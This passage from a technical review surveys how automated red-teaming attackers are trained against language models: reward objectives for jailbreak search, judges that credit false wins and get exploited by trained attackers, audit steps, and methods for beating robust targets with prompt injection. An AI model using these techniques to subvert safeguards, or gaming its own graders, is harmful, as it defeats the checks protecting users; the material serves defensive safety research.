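| Evolutionary search | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| AutoInject | 42.5% | 35.0% |

GCG and AutoInject differ in search method as well as objective, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The middle row is more informative because random changes, guided by a model's estimate of which string was more likely to carry out the injection, did better than GCG, which had full access to the target's gradients.

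### Other likelihood scores

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Atoxia*, score the probability of a complete answer instead of an opening. Their attacker receives a toxic answer $y^*$ and writes both a question $x$ and the first words of the target's reply, $y_{\text{pre}}$. The reward is

$$r=\log p_\phi(y^*\mid x,\,y_{\text{pre}}).$$

This ties the reward to harmful content, so a reply that agrees and then says nothing useful no longer earns it. But it brings back the problem that Zou and colleagues wanted to avoid, because one wording has to represent every harmful answer. A target that would readily give the same advice in other words may earn the attacker little reward. The builder also needs the target's log-probabilities and a way to write the start of its reply, which many commercial services don't offer. Du and colleagues avoid needing the log-probabilities by training on open models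 and transferring the attacks. The measured success of these transferred attacks depends on the grader. On GPT-4o-mini, a single attempt succeeded 39.4% of the time according to keyword matching and 13.5% according to a GPT-4o judge.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, use a comparison. Safety training makes some responses more likely than they were in the original model and others less likely. The change in log-probability shows what the training favored:

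$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_\phi(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_0$ is a reference model, ideally the target before safety training. Their attack, ReMiss, takes a harmless response $y^+$ (the target's own reply to the plain request, usually a refusal) and a harmful one $y^-$, and searches for added text that shrinks the gap

$$\Delta(x)=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-).$$

If safety training made the refusal eight times as likely and the harmful response half as likely, the gap is $\log 8-\log 0.5$, or about 2.8. A gap of zero means safety training no longer favors the refusal, and a negative gap means it favors the harmful response.

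Xie and colleagues first tested the measure on five models, each trained to behave harmfully when given a hidden trigger phrase. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger and nearly 99% with the right one. They then compared the gap with the kind of loss GCG uses, on attacks against Vicuna-13B. The reward gap had an AUROC of 0.97 and the loss 0.82, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks ahead of a randomly chosen failure. An attack counted as a success if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase, so the result shows that the gap predicts when a refusal will disappear, which is not quite the same as predicting harmful help.

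ReMiss needs response log-probabilities from the target and full access to a reference model. When Xie and colleagues removed the reference model and only raised the harmful response's probability while lowering the harmless one's, the share of requests that succeeded against Llama 2 within ten attempts fell from 10.6% to zero. A much smaller reference model brought the share back to 10.6%, although every first attempt failed.

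### Replacing the opening with judged responses

Geisler and colleagues keep GCG's search and change what it optimizes. Their objective is the expected score of the target's actual responses, the same response reward that trained attackers use. The judge is HarmBench's classifier, which answers yes or no to whether a response is harmful. They convert its answer into a number between 0 and 1:

$$r=\sigma\big(\log p_{\text{judge}}(\text{yes})-\log p_{\text{judge}}(\text{best other token})\big),$$

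where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. A score above 0.5 means that "yes" is the judge's most likely answer.

In each round, the search collects up to four responses: the usual agreeable opening, a random sample, the target's *greedy* response (the one it gives by always choosing the likeliest next token) and the likeliest harmful response it has produced so far. With $K$ responses $y_i$ and scores $r_i$, the search looks for token replacements that increase

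$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big]\log p_\phi(y_i\mid x).$$

The term in brackets compares each response's score with the average of the others. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the harmful response gets a weight of 0.8 and each harmless one gets about −0.27, so the search makes the harmful response more likely and the others less likely. When every response is harmless, the weights shrink towards zero and give the search no direction. Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the comparison so that the search moves away from all the responses in this case.

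The judged objective did better on every model they tried:

| Target | GCG, agreeable opening | GCG, judged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

Circuit breakers are a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. On requests where an attack had already worked against the undefended model, starting from that model's harmful response raised the success rate against the defense to 50%.

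The same judge supplied the reward and counted the successes, which weakens this evidence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* singles out this attack as one that may learn to exploit the judge, and HarmBench's judge is one of the three that Zhu and colleagues found to overcount successes. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Geisler and colleagues modified a different gradient attack, using one HarmBench judge for the reward and another, built on a different model, for the final count. Success rose from 54% to 84% on the larger Gemma and from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2. The improvement looks real, though its size is uncertain.

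The gain seems to come mainly from how the search chooses among candidates. Using the judged objective to choose among random token replacements beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. This is encouraging for builders without access to gradients, because a better score can make up for a cruder search. In one attack that Geisler and colleagues followed step by step, the agreeable opening became more likely at first, then less likely once the target was giving harmful answers, whereas GCG would have kept optimizing for that opening.

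### Why one response is not enough

A score from one response is partly luck, and averaging several responses reduces the noise. For an attack that works 30% of the time, the average of four responses has a standard error of 23 percentage points, and all four fail in about a quarter of cases. With sixteen responses, the standard error is 11 points. During training, this noise matters most when the algorithm compares attacks within a small group, because it may reward the luckiest attack instead of the best one. Over many groups, the luck averages out. A builder with a fixed budget can therefore test many attacks once each or fewer attacks several times each. For agents, every response is a complete run through a task, so repeats use up the budget quickly.

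An attack can be scored by the average harm of the target's responses, which measures how reliable the attack is, or by the maximum, which measures what a persistent user can eventually extract. The two can rank attacks differently. Suppose every response to one attack scores 0.3 for harm, while a tenth of the responses to another score 1 and the rest score 0. The first attack has the higher average, 0.3 against 0.1, but someone who tries the second 50 times has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one fully harmful response.

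Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, argue that attack research has neglected the second question. GCG normally uses less than 0.01% of its computation to generate a response, because it optimizes at length and then checks one greedy answer. Shifting some computation from optimization to repeated sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation. It also changed which models looked safest. Beyer and colleagues found that many common optimization strategies hardly changed how harmful the target's responses were, so some of the search's apparent progress may just have been another draw from the same distribution. However, taking the maximum over more samples gives the grader more chances to make a mistake in the attacker's favor.

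### The methods compared

Most of these methods could use a different grader, so the weaknesses below apply to the combinations of method and grader that researchers have tested.

| Attack method | What it scores | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (Zou and colleagues) | Probability of an agreeable opening | Target's gradients | The answer that follows may be harmless or incomplete |
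| GCG with AdvPrefix (Zhu and colleagues) | Probability of an opening chosen for the target | Gradients, and a way to start the target's reply | Still scores only the opening |
| Atoxia (Du and colleagues) | Probability of a given toxic answer | Log-probabilities, and a way to start the target's reply | One wording stands for all harmful answers |
| ReMiss (Xie and colleagues) | Whether safety training still favors a harmless response over a harmful one | Log-probabilities and a reference model | Depends heavily on the reference model |
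| GCG with judged responses (Geisler and colleagues) | A judge's score for sampled responses | Gradients and a judge | Can exploit the judge's errors |
| Reinforcement learning with a classifier (Perez and colleagues) | Probability that the reply is offensive | Responses only | Finds only the harms the classifier covers |
| Rule-based rewards (Beutel and colleagues) | Whether the reply meets the goal's own criterion | Responses only | The attacker neglects the criterion when a general safety score is easier to raise |
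| Generated rubrics (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*) | Answers to five questions about the reply | Responses only | Expensive judge, and a much smaller gain on new goals |
| AutoInject (Chen and colleagues) | Whether the agent took the injected action | Queries, and knowledge of what the agent did | The check returns zero for almost every early attempt |

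## Checking that rewarded attacks really succeeded

All of these graders make mistakes, and an attacker trained on their scores gains as much from causing a grading mistake as from a real failure. A *false win* is an attack that the grader counts as a success even though the intended failure did not happen. False wins inflate the reported success rate, and during training they teach the attacker to write more attacks like them.

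### When false wins outnumber real ones

When real successes are rare, even a small grader error rate can mean that most rewarded attacks actually failed. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts and 1% of them succeed. A grader that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly credits 3% of the failures will reward 9 successes and about 30 failures.

| | Attempts | Credited as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 10 | 9 |
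| Failures | 990 | about 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 39 |

Only 9 of the 39 credited wins are real, and the reported success rate of 3.9% is almost four times the true one. If $\pi$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the grader catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly credits, then the share of credited wins that are real, known as the grader's *precision*, is

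$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Against a weak target that fails 30% of the time, the same grader would credit 270 real successes and 21 false ones, a precision of 93%. So a grader that did well in tests on an easy target becomes less trustworthy as the target improves.

*ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attacker for long conversations, reports a judge that counts about 12% of failed attacks as successes and misses about 15% of successful ones. The paper puts the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. But the two kinds of mistake offset each other enough to keep the error that small only if the true success rate is between roughly 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would be 13%.

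Making many attempts has a similar effect. Best-of-N, one of the attacks tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly counted one failure in a thousand as a success, 10,000 failures would produce about ten false successes. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, measured using human labels.

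### Why training makes it worse

In those examples the mistakes are accidents. A trained attacker can learn to cause them. The average reward of an attack $x$ is

$$\bar r(x)=s(x)\,t(x)+\big(1-s(x)\big)f(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is the chance that $x$ really succeeds, and $t(x)$ and $f(x)$ are the grader's catch rate and false-positive rate on the responses that $x$ gets. Training increases the sum, whichever term supplies the increase. Against a robust target, $s(x)$ is close to zero for nearly every attack, but $f(x)$ may vary a lot. If most failed attacks have a 3% chance of credit and one odd phrasing has a 40% chance, that phrasing earns over ten times the reward without ever working. When it is the only credited attack in a group of eight, it gets the same advantage of about +2.6 as a real success would. Any bonus for variety is open to gaming in the same way.

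In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's mistakes a model learns to exploit. A small model answered mathematics problems, rather than red-teaming another model, and a language-model judge compared its answers with the correct ones. These judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 known flaws, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the model produced the text that triggers the flaw by how often the judge accepted that text. The model learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of 36 training runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest product in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

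Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a group contains few correct answers, so any nonsense that is accepted gets a large advantage. Red-teaming a robust target probably resembles these hard problems. But the model almost never produced such nonsense on its own. Lyu and colleagues had to plant it in the model's earlier training data, and no exploitation occurred in runs where they did not. When they repeated two runs with the exploited flaw blocked, the model exploited a different flaw, just 10 and 20 training steps later than before.

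### Kinds of false win

Some graders score refusals as compliance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat with a reward from a hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model. The attacker learned to ask for ways to harm groups with made-up names. The target refused in all four examples they print, yet the RoBERTa classifier scored the exchanges' toxicity between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama-Guard, a predecessor of LlamaGuard-3, scored them between 0.00 and 0.02. The RoBERTa classifier may have erred because it scored the prompt and response together, and the refusals repeated the violent wording of the requests.

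Two other training methods had the same problem with this classifier. Lee and colleagues therefore used Llama-Guard as the reward for all their safety-trained targets, and kept RoBERTa only for two older models without safety training. This stopped the attacker from earning rewards for plain refusals. But they also used Llama-Guard to measure the final success rates, and some of its scores are doubtful, such as the 0.92 it gave to a bland overview of how to mix powders into pills.

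An explicit check for refusals helps too. In *Red-TTT* (2026), the attacker keeps training while it attacks, and its reward includes a graded compliance score that is zero when the check detects a refusal. Pattern-matching detectors are weaker because, as *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* points out, a target can refuse in ways that the detector's programmer did not foresee. That paper also describes a harder case, in which the target declines the exact request but supplies code for part of it. Only a security expert could say whether that code is dangerous.

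A grader can also detect a real failure but credit it to the wrong goal. To reduce this risk, Bullwinkel and colleagues have a judge score each response from 0 to 10 on whether it serves the assigned goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The reward depends on $a\,(c+d)$, so a very harmful response to the wrong goal earns close to nothing. However, because harm and detail are added, a detailed but harmless response can earn half the maximum if the judge decides it serves the goal.

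Sometimes a response meets the written criterion without showing that the attack really succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker had to make a model protected by StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, output a particular term. The attacker could choose both the term and the surrounding prompt. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The resulting high score was little evidence of whether the defense worked.

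Other false wins come from technical faults rather than the target's judgment. A filter may be offline, or may let everything through when it breaks, so harmful text passes unchecked. The target may return an empty reply. The judge may produce text that the scoring program can't parse, and a badly chosen default then records the error as a score.

Finally, an attack may leave out something it had to contain, such as the phone number it was supposed to get past a detector of personal data. Wallace and colleagues address a broader version of this problem by giving zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules of its scenario.

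### The Reward Integrity study

The fullest account of these problems in a working system is *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, by researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They trained an attacker against the guardrails (filters) that screen users' requests and the model's replies in a financial-services application. When they checked early results by hand, they could confirm fewer successful attacks than the reward had counted.

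Training runs for 50 rounds, each with 4 goals and 12 attacks per goal. The attacker is an open model with 21 billion parameters, modified to remove its refusals. A scorer gives each outcome a compliance score $c$ between 0 and 1, where a low score means that the target broke the rules. The reward is $1-c$, and a score below 0.25 counts as breaking the rules. The scorer depends on the objective. For example, code checks whether a reply copies passages from the application's hidden instructions, while a language model judges whether a reply violates a policy.

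If the target returns nothing or the scorer's output is unreadable, the system sets $c=1$, as if the target had complied fully with its rules, so that the fault doesn't count as a successful attack. It then leaves the attempt out of training, so that the attacker isn't penalized for an attack that coincided with an outage, and logs it separately.

For attacks on the personal-data detector, the system withholds any reward unless the text contains the exact value that the attacker had to include. A phone number ending in 0148 does not count if the assigned one ends in 0147. The live system uses a direct text match, which can reject legitimate disguises such as unusual Unicode letters or added separators. The researchers therefore compared other ways to check, using 800 queries on attacks written by the attacker:

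| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Overlooked a value that was present | Accepted a value that was absent | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model checker | 87.8% | 11.0% | 13.5% | not given |
| Reading the text as an image, then matching | 88.0% | 19.0% | 5.0% | 0.32 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.8% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.6 s |
| Jev | 97.3% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.18 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on present values and the accuracy on absent ones. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, returns decisions rather than written answers. It beats Opus by only a handful of cases but is twenty times faster. Of the two errors in the table, accepting an absent value rewards a fake attack, while overlooking a present one discards a real attack that the attacker should have learned from.

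The study's main result is that the judge, Opus 4.8, credited some attacks with breaks even though they had not achieved their goals. Its instructions already told it to reject breaks caused by an unrelated failure. The researchers collected 274 credited breaks where Opus's explanation suggested that the reply might have failed in some other way. One author compared the goal, success criterion and reply in each case and found that none of the 274 attacks had achieved its goal. The paper gives an invented example in which the attacker's goal is a cake recipe. The reply gives away someone's email address and phone number but no recipe, and the judge records a break.

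Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false wins, or 81%. A grader that rejected nearly everything would score even higher on this test, but Jev rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited in a general collection of recorded attacks. Its rejections therefore seem to concentrate on false wins, although nobody knows how many of the breaks it rejected in the general collection were real.

Only one person reviewed the cases, and a second reviewer might have disagreed. The researchers selected only cases that were already under suspicion, so the figure of 274 can't be used to estimate how common such errors are among all attacks. The selection also relied on explanations that revealed the error, so it would miss wrong verdicts with convincing explanations. The researchers did not train an attacker with Jev as the judge, so the effect on what an attacker learns is unknown.

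### Why agreement is not correctness

Researchers usually test a new grader by measuring how often it agrees with the current one. In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned Laya, a small model with 421 million parameters, on Opus's verdicts. This raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%, compared with 80.3% for Jev. Laya's higher agreement does not show that it is the better replacement, because a model trained to copy Opus may also copy its false wins, and the researchers did not test Laya on the 274 cases. The two agreement rates are also not directly comparable, because the published precision and recall figures imply that Opus had recorded a break in about 57% of the exchanges used to test Jev but only about 21% of those used to test Laya.

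A grader can also agree with a reference judge on most responses while missing every successful attack. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them but labeled none compliant, while the reference judge labeled 128 compliant. The reference judge labeled 72% of the responses refusals, so a program that always answered "refusal" would have scored almost as well. Llama-3.1-8B labeled most of the compliant responses as evasions, probably because many were framed as fiction or history. An attacker trained on its verdicts would have received no reward for any of those successes.

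As an easy check, Bin Safi suggests printing how often each grader uses each label. The reference judge was not fully accurate either. On smaller samples from this set and a second one, human annotators found compliance in 28% and 27% of responses, while the reference judge had found it in 15% and 16.5%.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request but consistently disagreed with the human labels. When three of them were wrong about a response, the fourth was usually wrong too.

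### An audit procedure

A builder can't review every attack, but a modest sample shows how far to trust the reward.

1. **Test the grader before training.** Give it refusals, empty replies and failures that belong to a different goal, and count how many it credits. Then sample the untrained attacker to see which of these mistakes it already triggers. By the results of Lyu and colleagues, a common mistake with a moderate chance of credit may be a bigger danger than a rare one that always gets it.

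2. **Sample the wins at random.** Draw from every goal and from early and late in training, because the attacker's tricks change. If 23 of 100 sampled wins prove real, the true share is probably between 15% and 32%. Multiplying the number of credited wins by the confirmed share gives an estimate of the real successes. Some uncredited attempts belong in the sample as well, though missed successes are expensive to find this way. In the example of 1,000 attacks, the 961 uncredited attempts contain just one.

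3. **Review them blind.** Reviewers need the goal, the success criterion, the attack and the full response, including an agent's actions. They should not get the grader's score or explanation, and the uncredited attempts mixed into the sample stop them from assuming that everything in front of them is a win. At least two people should label some of the same cases independently. For *ATTCK-R*, two doctoral students in cybersecurity each labeled a random sample of conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. Reviewers should also describe what the attacks are doing, since a person who reads twenty of them will notice a repeated string that no success rate reveals.

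4. **Run a second grader that the attacker has not trained against.** It should come from a different model family or work by a different method, and it can score every win, not just the sample. If the share of wins that it accepts falls as training goes on, the attacker is probably learning the first grader's mistakes. *Red-TTT* lacks this protection because HarmBench's classifier supplies the main part of the reward and also decides the reported successes. The second grader needs checking against the human labels too, as it may share the first one's errors.

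5. **Record unresolved cases separately.** Outages, unreadable scores and cases on which reviewers can't agree are neither wins nor losses. If reviewers confirm 9 of 39 wins, reject 26 and can't settle 4, then between 9 and 13 are real, and the report should give that range. The researchers behind *ATTCK-R* removed 21 broken conversations from their sample of 300 and said so, which lets readers judge how much the removal could matter.

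6. **Fix the grader and audit again.** Correcting one mistake changes which attacks earn a reward, and the attacker may soon find another, so the audit's results apply only to the grader and the stage of training that it covered.

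## Learning when almost every attack fails

When an accurate grader no longer counts false wins, nearly every attack on a robust target scores zero, so the attacker has almost nothing to learn from. This problem, called *sparse reward*, is the main drawback of response rewards.

Group-relative training suffers badly from it because it learns only from differences within a group. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group *informative* if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each attack on a goal succeeds with probability $s$, a group of $K$ attacks is informative with probability

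$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K .$$

The last term hardly matters when successes are rare. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* uses a training schedule of 200 groups of 12 attacks, which gives realistic numbers for the formula.

| Success rate per attack | Chance that a group of 12 is informative | Informative groups expected out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 92 |
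| 1% | 11% | 23 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 2 |
| 0.05% | 0.6% | 1 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker learns from about two groups in 2,400 attempts. The other groups each contain twelve identical scores, so all their advantages are zero. The table also assumes that all goals are equally hard. If the successes are concentrated on a few goals, even fewer groups are informative.

After training on attacks from GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, according to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red. An untrained attacker would presumably succeed even less often.

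### Partial credit

One remedy is to give partial rewards to failed attacks that come closer to succeeding. Suppose four attacks on the same goal earn rewards of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and only the last counts as a pass. The third might have drawn a vague partial answer, while the first two drew flat refusals. Pass-fail rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 1, which score the third attack the same as the first two. The graded rewards have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.25 and 0.43 for the pass-fail rewards.

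| Attack | Graded reward | Advantage | Pass-fail reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.4 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |

Training with graded rewards makes the third attack, a near miss, more likely, whereas pass-fail rewards make it less likely, by as much as the two attacks that failed completely. Without the fourth attack in the group, the pass-fail scores would all have been zero, but training with graded rewards would still have made the near miss more likely.

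The risk of rewarding partial answers is that they may never turn into full failures. Suppose a full failure is worth 1 and a refusal 0. One attack always gets a partial answer worth 0.4, while another gets a full failure 30% of the time and a refusal otherwise. The first has the higher average reward, 0.4 against 0.3, but never succeeds. If an attacker settles on the first attack, its rewards will rise even though it finds no failures.

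Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. If three attacks score 0 and the fourth scores 0.05, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a complete success would get in its place. *Reward Integrity* adds 0.1 to the standard deviation before dividing, which gives the score of 0.05 an advantage of +0.31 and a complete success +1.41. It also discards groups whose scores are nearly identical, so that training doesn't amplify meaningless differences.

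Some builders give partial credit for the attack itself rather than for the target's response. *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which trains an attacker against an agent that uses tools, rewards each attack with a judge's score from 0 to 1 for how coherent its strategy is, and adds 1 for a confirmed success. A perfectly coherent attack that fails can therefore earn half as much as one that succeeds. The coherence score discourages gibberish but gives the attacker no information about where the target is weak.

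AutoInject, the attacker that Chen and colleagues tested in AgentDojo, instead uses a feedback model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare each new attack with the best one so far. The model estimates the probability that the new attack is more likely to succeed. That probability becomes part of the reward, so two attacks that both fail can still get different scores. The estimate is based only on the attack texts, but the target's behavior helps determine which attack counts as the best so far.

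On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the comparison raised the attack success rate against GPT-5-nano from 25.0% to 36.6%. It made little difference against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano (97.7% with it and 95.1% without), because real successes already gave the attacker enough to learn from. Chen and colleagues adjust the weight of the comparison during training so that it doesn't outweigh real successes once they appear.

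### An easy target alongside the robust one

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) obtains a denser reward by adding a second target. Its attacker, RL-Hammer, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to rewrite a malicious instruction so that an agent will carry it out. With ordinary group-relative training, the attacker's success rate reached about 60% against an undefended copy of the same Llama model but stayed near zero against models with defenses.

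Training on the easy model first and then switching didn't work either, since the attacker still earned almost nothing against GPT-4o. But Wen and colleagues noticed that partway through training on the easy model, the attacker sometimes found tricks that also worked on a robust one. It later lost them as it specialized. They therefore sent every attack to both targets from the start and combined the results into one reward:

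| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Succeeds on both targets | 1 |
| Succeeds on the robust target only | $\alpha$ |
| Succeeds on the easy target only | $1-\alpha$ |
| Fails on both | 0 |

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0.5$, the reward is the share of targets that the attack beat. Early in training, the differences in reward within a group come from the easy target. Once most attacks beat that target, an attack that also beats the robust one scores above the group's average. In a group with rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the two attacks that beat only the easy target have an advantage of zero, and the one that beat both has an advantage of +1.41. When Wen and colleagues replaced this soft reward with a hard one, training was much slower and produced much weaker attacks.

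The KL penalty was also removed because even a small one noticeably lowered the attacker's rewards. Without it, the attacker tended to settle on a single pattern for every goal.

The main tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. These were the success rates on 100 test cases in 2025, each for an attacker trained on the robust target named and the easy Llama model:

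| Robust target | Untrained attacker | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B, trained to ignore injections | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 (with GPT-5-mini as an additional target) | 0% | 72% |

An attacker trained only on the easy model scored 0% against GPT-4o, so the attack's success depended on joint training. But attacks are easier in the two-tool setting. In AgentDojo, where the agent can choose among all the tools in its environment, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the shortfall reflects the difficulty of the tasks, since GPT-4o carried out the same instructions only 63% of the time, and Claude only 40%, when they came openly from the user.

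### Making more of rare successes

A few successes can also hurt training. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B in the ordinary way and found that it copied the few attacks that worked. Its outputs became more alike, so it was less likely to find better attacks, and it soon stopped exploring. The usual measure of exploration is *entropy*, which is high when the attacker spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one.

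The PISmith method makes two changes to group-relative training. The first is an entropy bonus that applies only when entropy is below a set level. Without that limit, the bonus would dominate while rewards are scarce and push the attacker into writing random text. The bonus is up to ten times as strong when nearly every attack fails as when at least half succeed. It replaces the KL penalty, which also encourages entropy but keeps the attacker close to a general-purpose model that has little knowledge of attacking.

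The second change gives rare successes more weight. If $\bar r$ is the share of attacks in a group that succeed, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

$$\gamma(\bar r)=1+4\cdot\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}\qquad\text{when }\bar r<0.5,$$

and leaves it alone otherwise. PISmith uses groups of 15. With one success in a group, the success normally gets an advantage of +3.7 and each of the 14 failures gets −0.27, so the failures together weigh as much as the success. The multiplier is about 4.5, which raises the success to +16.7. The reasoning is that a success reveals a concrete weakness, while a failure rules out just one of countless bad attacks.

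Yin, Geng and colleagues trained on 100 question-answering examples and tested on 13 datasets, averaging the success rate per attempt:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary group-relative training | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| PISmith (both changes) | 87% |

Giving successful attacks extra weight did little on its own because hardly any attacks succeeded. It helped once the entropy bonus had kept the attacker exploring long enough to find some that worked.

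The multiplier makes an accurate grader more important. If the one "success" in a group is a false win, PISmith strengthens it just as much as it would a real one.

### When there are no successes at all

PISmith and RL-Hammer both need the attacker to beat the robust target occasionally. By September 2026, their attackers could no longer do this against the strongest targets. Yin, Jin and colleagues tried both methods on GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, using a 4-billion-parameter attacker and AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases in realistic agent tasks. Both methods scored 0%, even with ten attempts at each case. PISmith's multiplier has no effect when there are no successes, and RL-Hammer's joint reward depends only on the easy target when the robust one never fails.

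Their solution is a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly robust targets in which each stage continues with the attacker from the stage before. Each stage uses PISmith's training method, and only the target changes. The choice of steps turned out to be critical:

| Targets, in order | Final test against | Success per attempt | Cases broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
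| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was too weak to prepare the attacker for Luna, and GPT-5-nano alone did not prepare it for Terra. This may also explain why Wen and colleagues failed when they switched from an easy model to GPT-4o. The attacker trained only on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks, so part of the test was familiar. After the full curriculum, it succeeded against Terra within ten attempts in 31.7% of cases on the unfamiliar shopping tasks, compared with 58.3% on the GitHub tasks.

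Before each stage, Yin, Jin and colleagues freeze the attacker, measure its success rate against candidate targets, and choose the most robust target it can beat at least occasionally. This takes far less compute than finding out after a full training run that the target was too robust, but the test needs enough attempts. Zero successes in 300 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of 1%, and at that rate about one in seven groups of 15 attempts would contain a success for the attacker to learn from.

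A builder can also vary the difficulty of the goals. The system in *Reward Integrity* starts with detailed goals and adds vaguer ones as the attacker accumulates wins.

### Showing the attacker what happened

A score captures little of what an agent did. An attack could score zero because the agent never read the injected text, because it recognized the attack, or because it started to comply and then called the wrong tool. An attacker that knows which of these happened can make a better second attempt.

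OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that can test drafts before submitting a final attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. While still reasoning, the attacker can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and test it again, several times if needed. In OpenAI's example, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. Some workflows the attacker induced ran to hundreds of steps, with success or failure known only at the end.

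Testing drafts makes rewards less sparse because the attacker submits the best of several attacks. If every draft has a 1% chance of working, an attacker that tests ten and submits one that worked will succeed about 10% of the time, provided the attack works again. The chance that a group of 12 is informative rises from 11% to about 70%. But the group now requires at least ten times as many queries. Spending those queries on ten ordinary groups would produce slightly more than one informative group on average, so testing drafts uses queries more efficiently only if the attacker learns from one draft to the next.

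Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that revised its attack after each query to the target with one that made the same number of independent attempts. In both conditions, the attacker was an internal model without the usual refusals, and it received no training during the experiment. Its task was to write a low-priority message that made a GPT-5-series model break an instruction from its developer or system message. Wallace and colleagues measured the share of problems with at least one success. This share rose with more queries in both conditions, but it was higher with revision for the same number of queries, and the gap grew as the number increased.

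The reported curves cover one attacker and one target, so the size of the gain for other pairs is uncertain. The query tool returns the target's full run, its token probabilities and comments from judge models, and the experiment does not show which of these helped. The query count also leaves out the attacker's own computation, which grows as the attacker rereads a longer history of attempts.

GPT-Red trains with this tool, but only its final attack earns a reward. In one case, it used the tool to find a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range it could be in. If each query halves the range, 14 queries are enough to find one PIN among 10,000, whereas guessing one by one would take about 5,000 on average.

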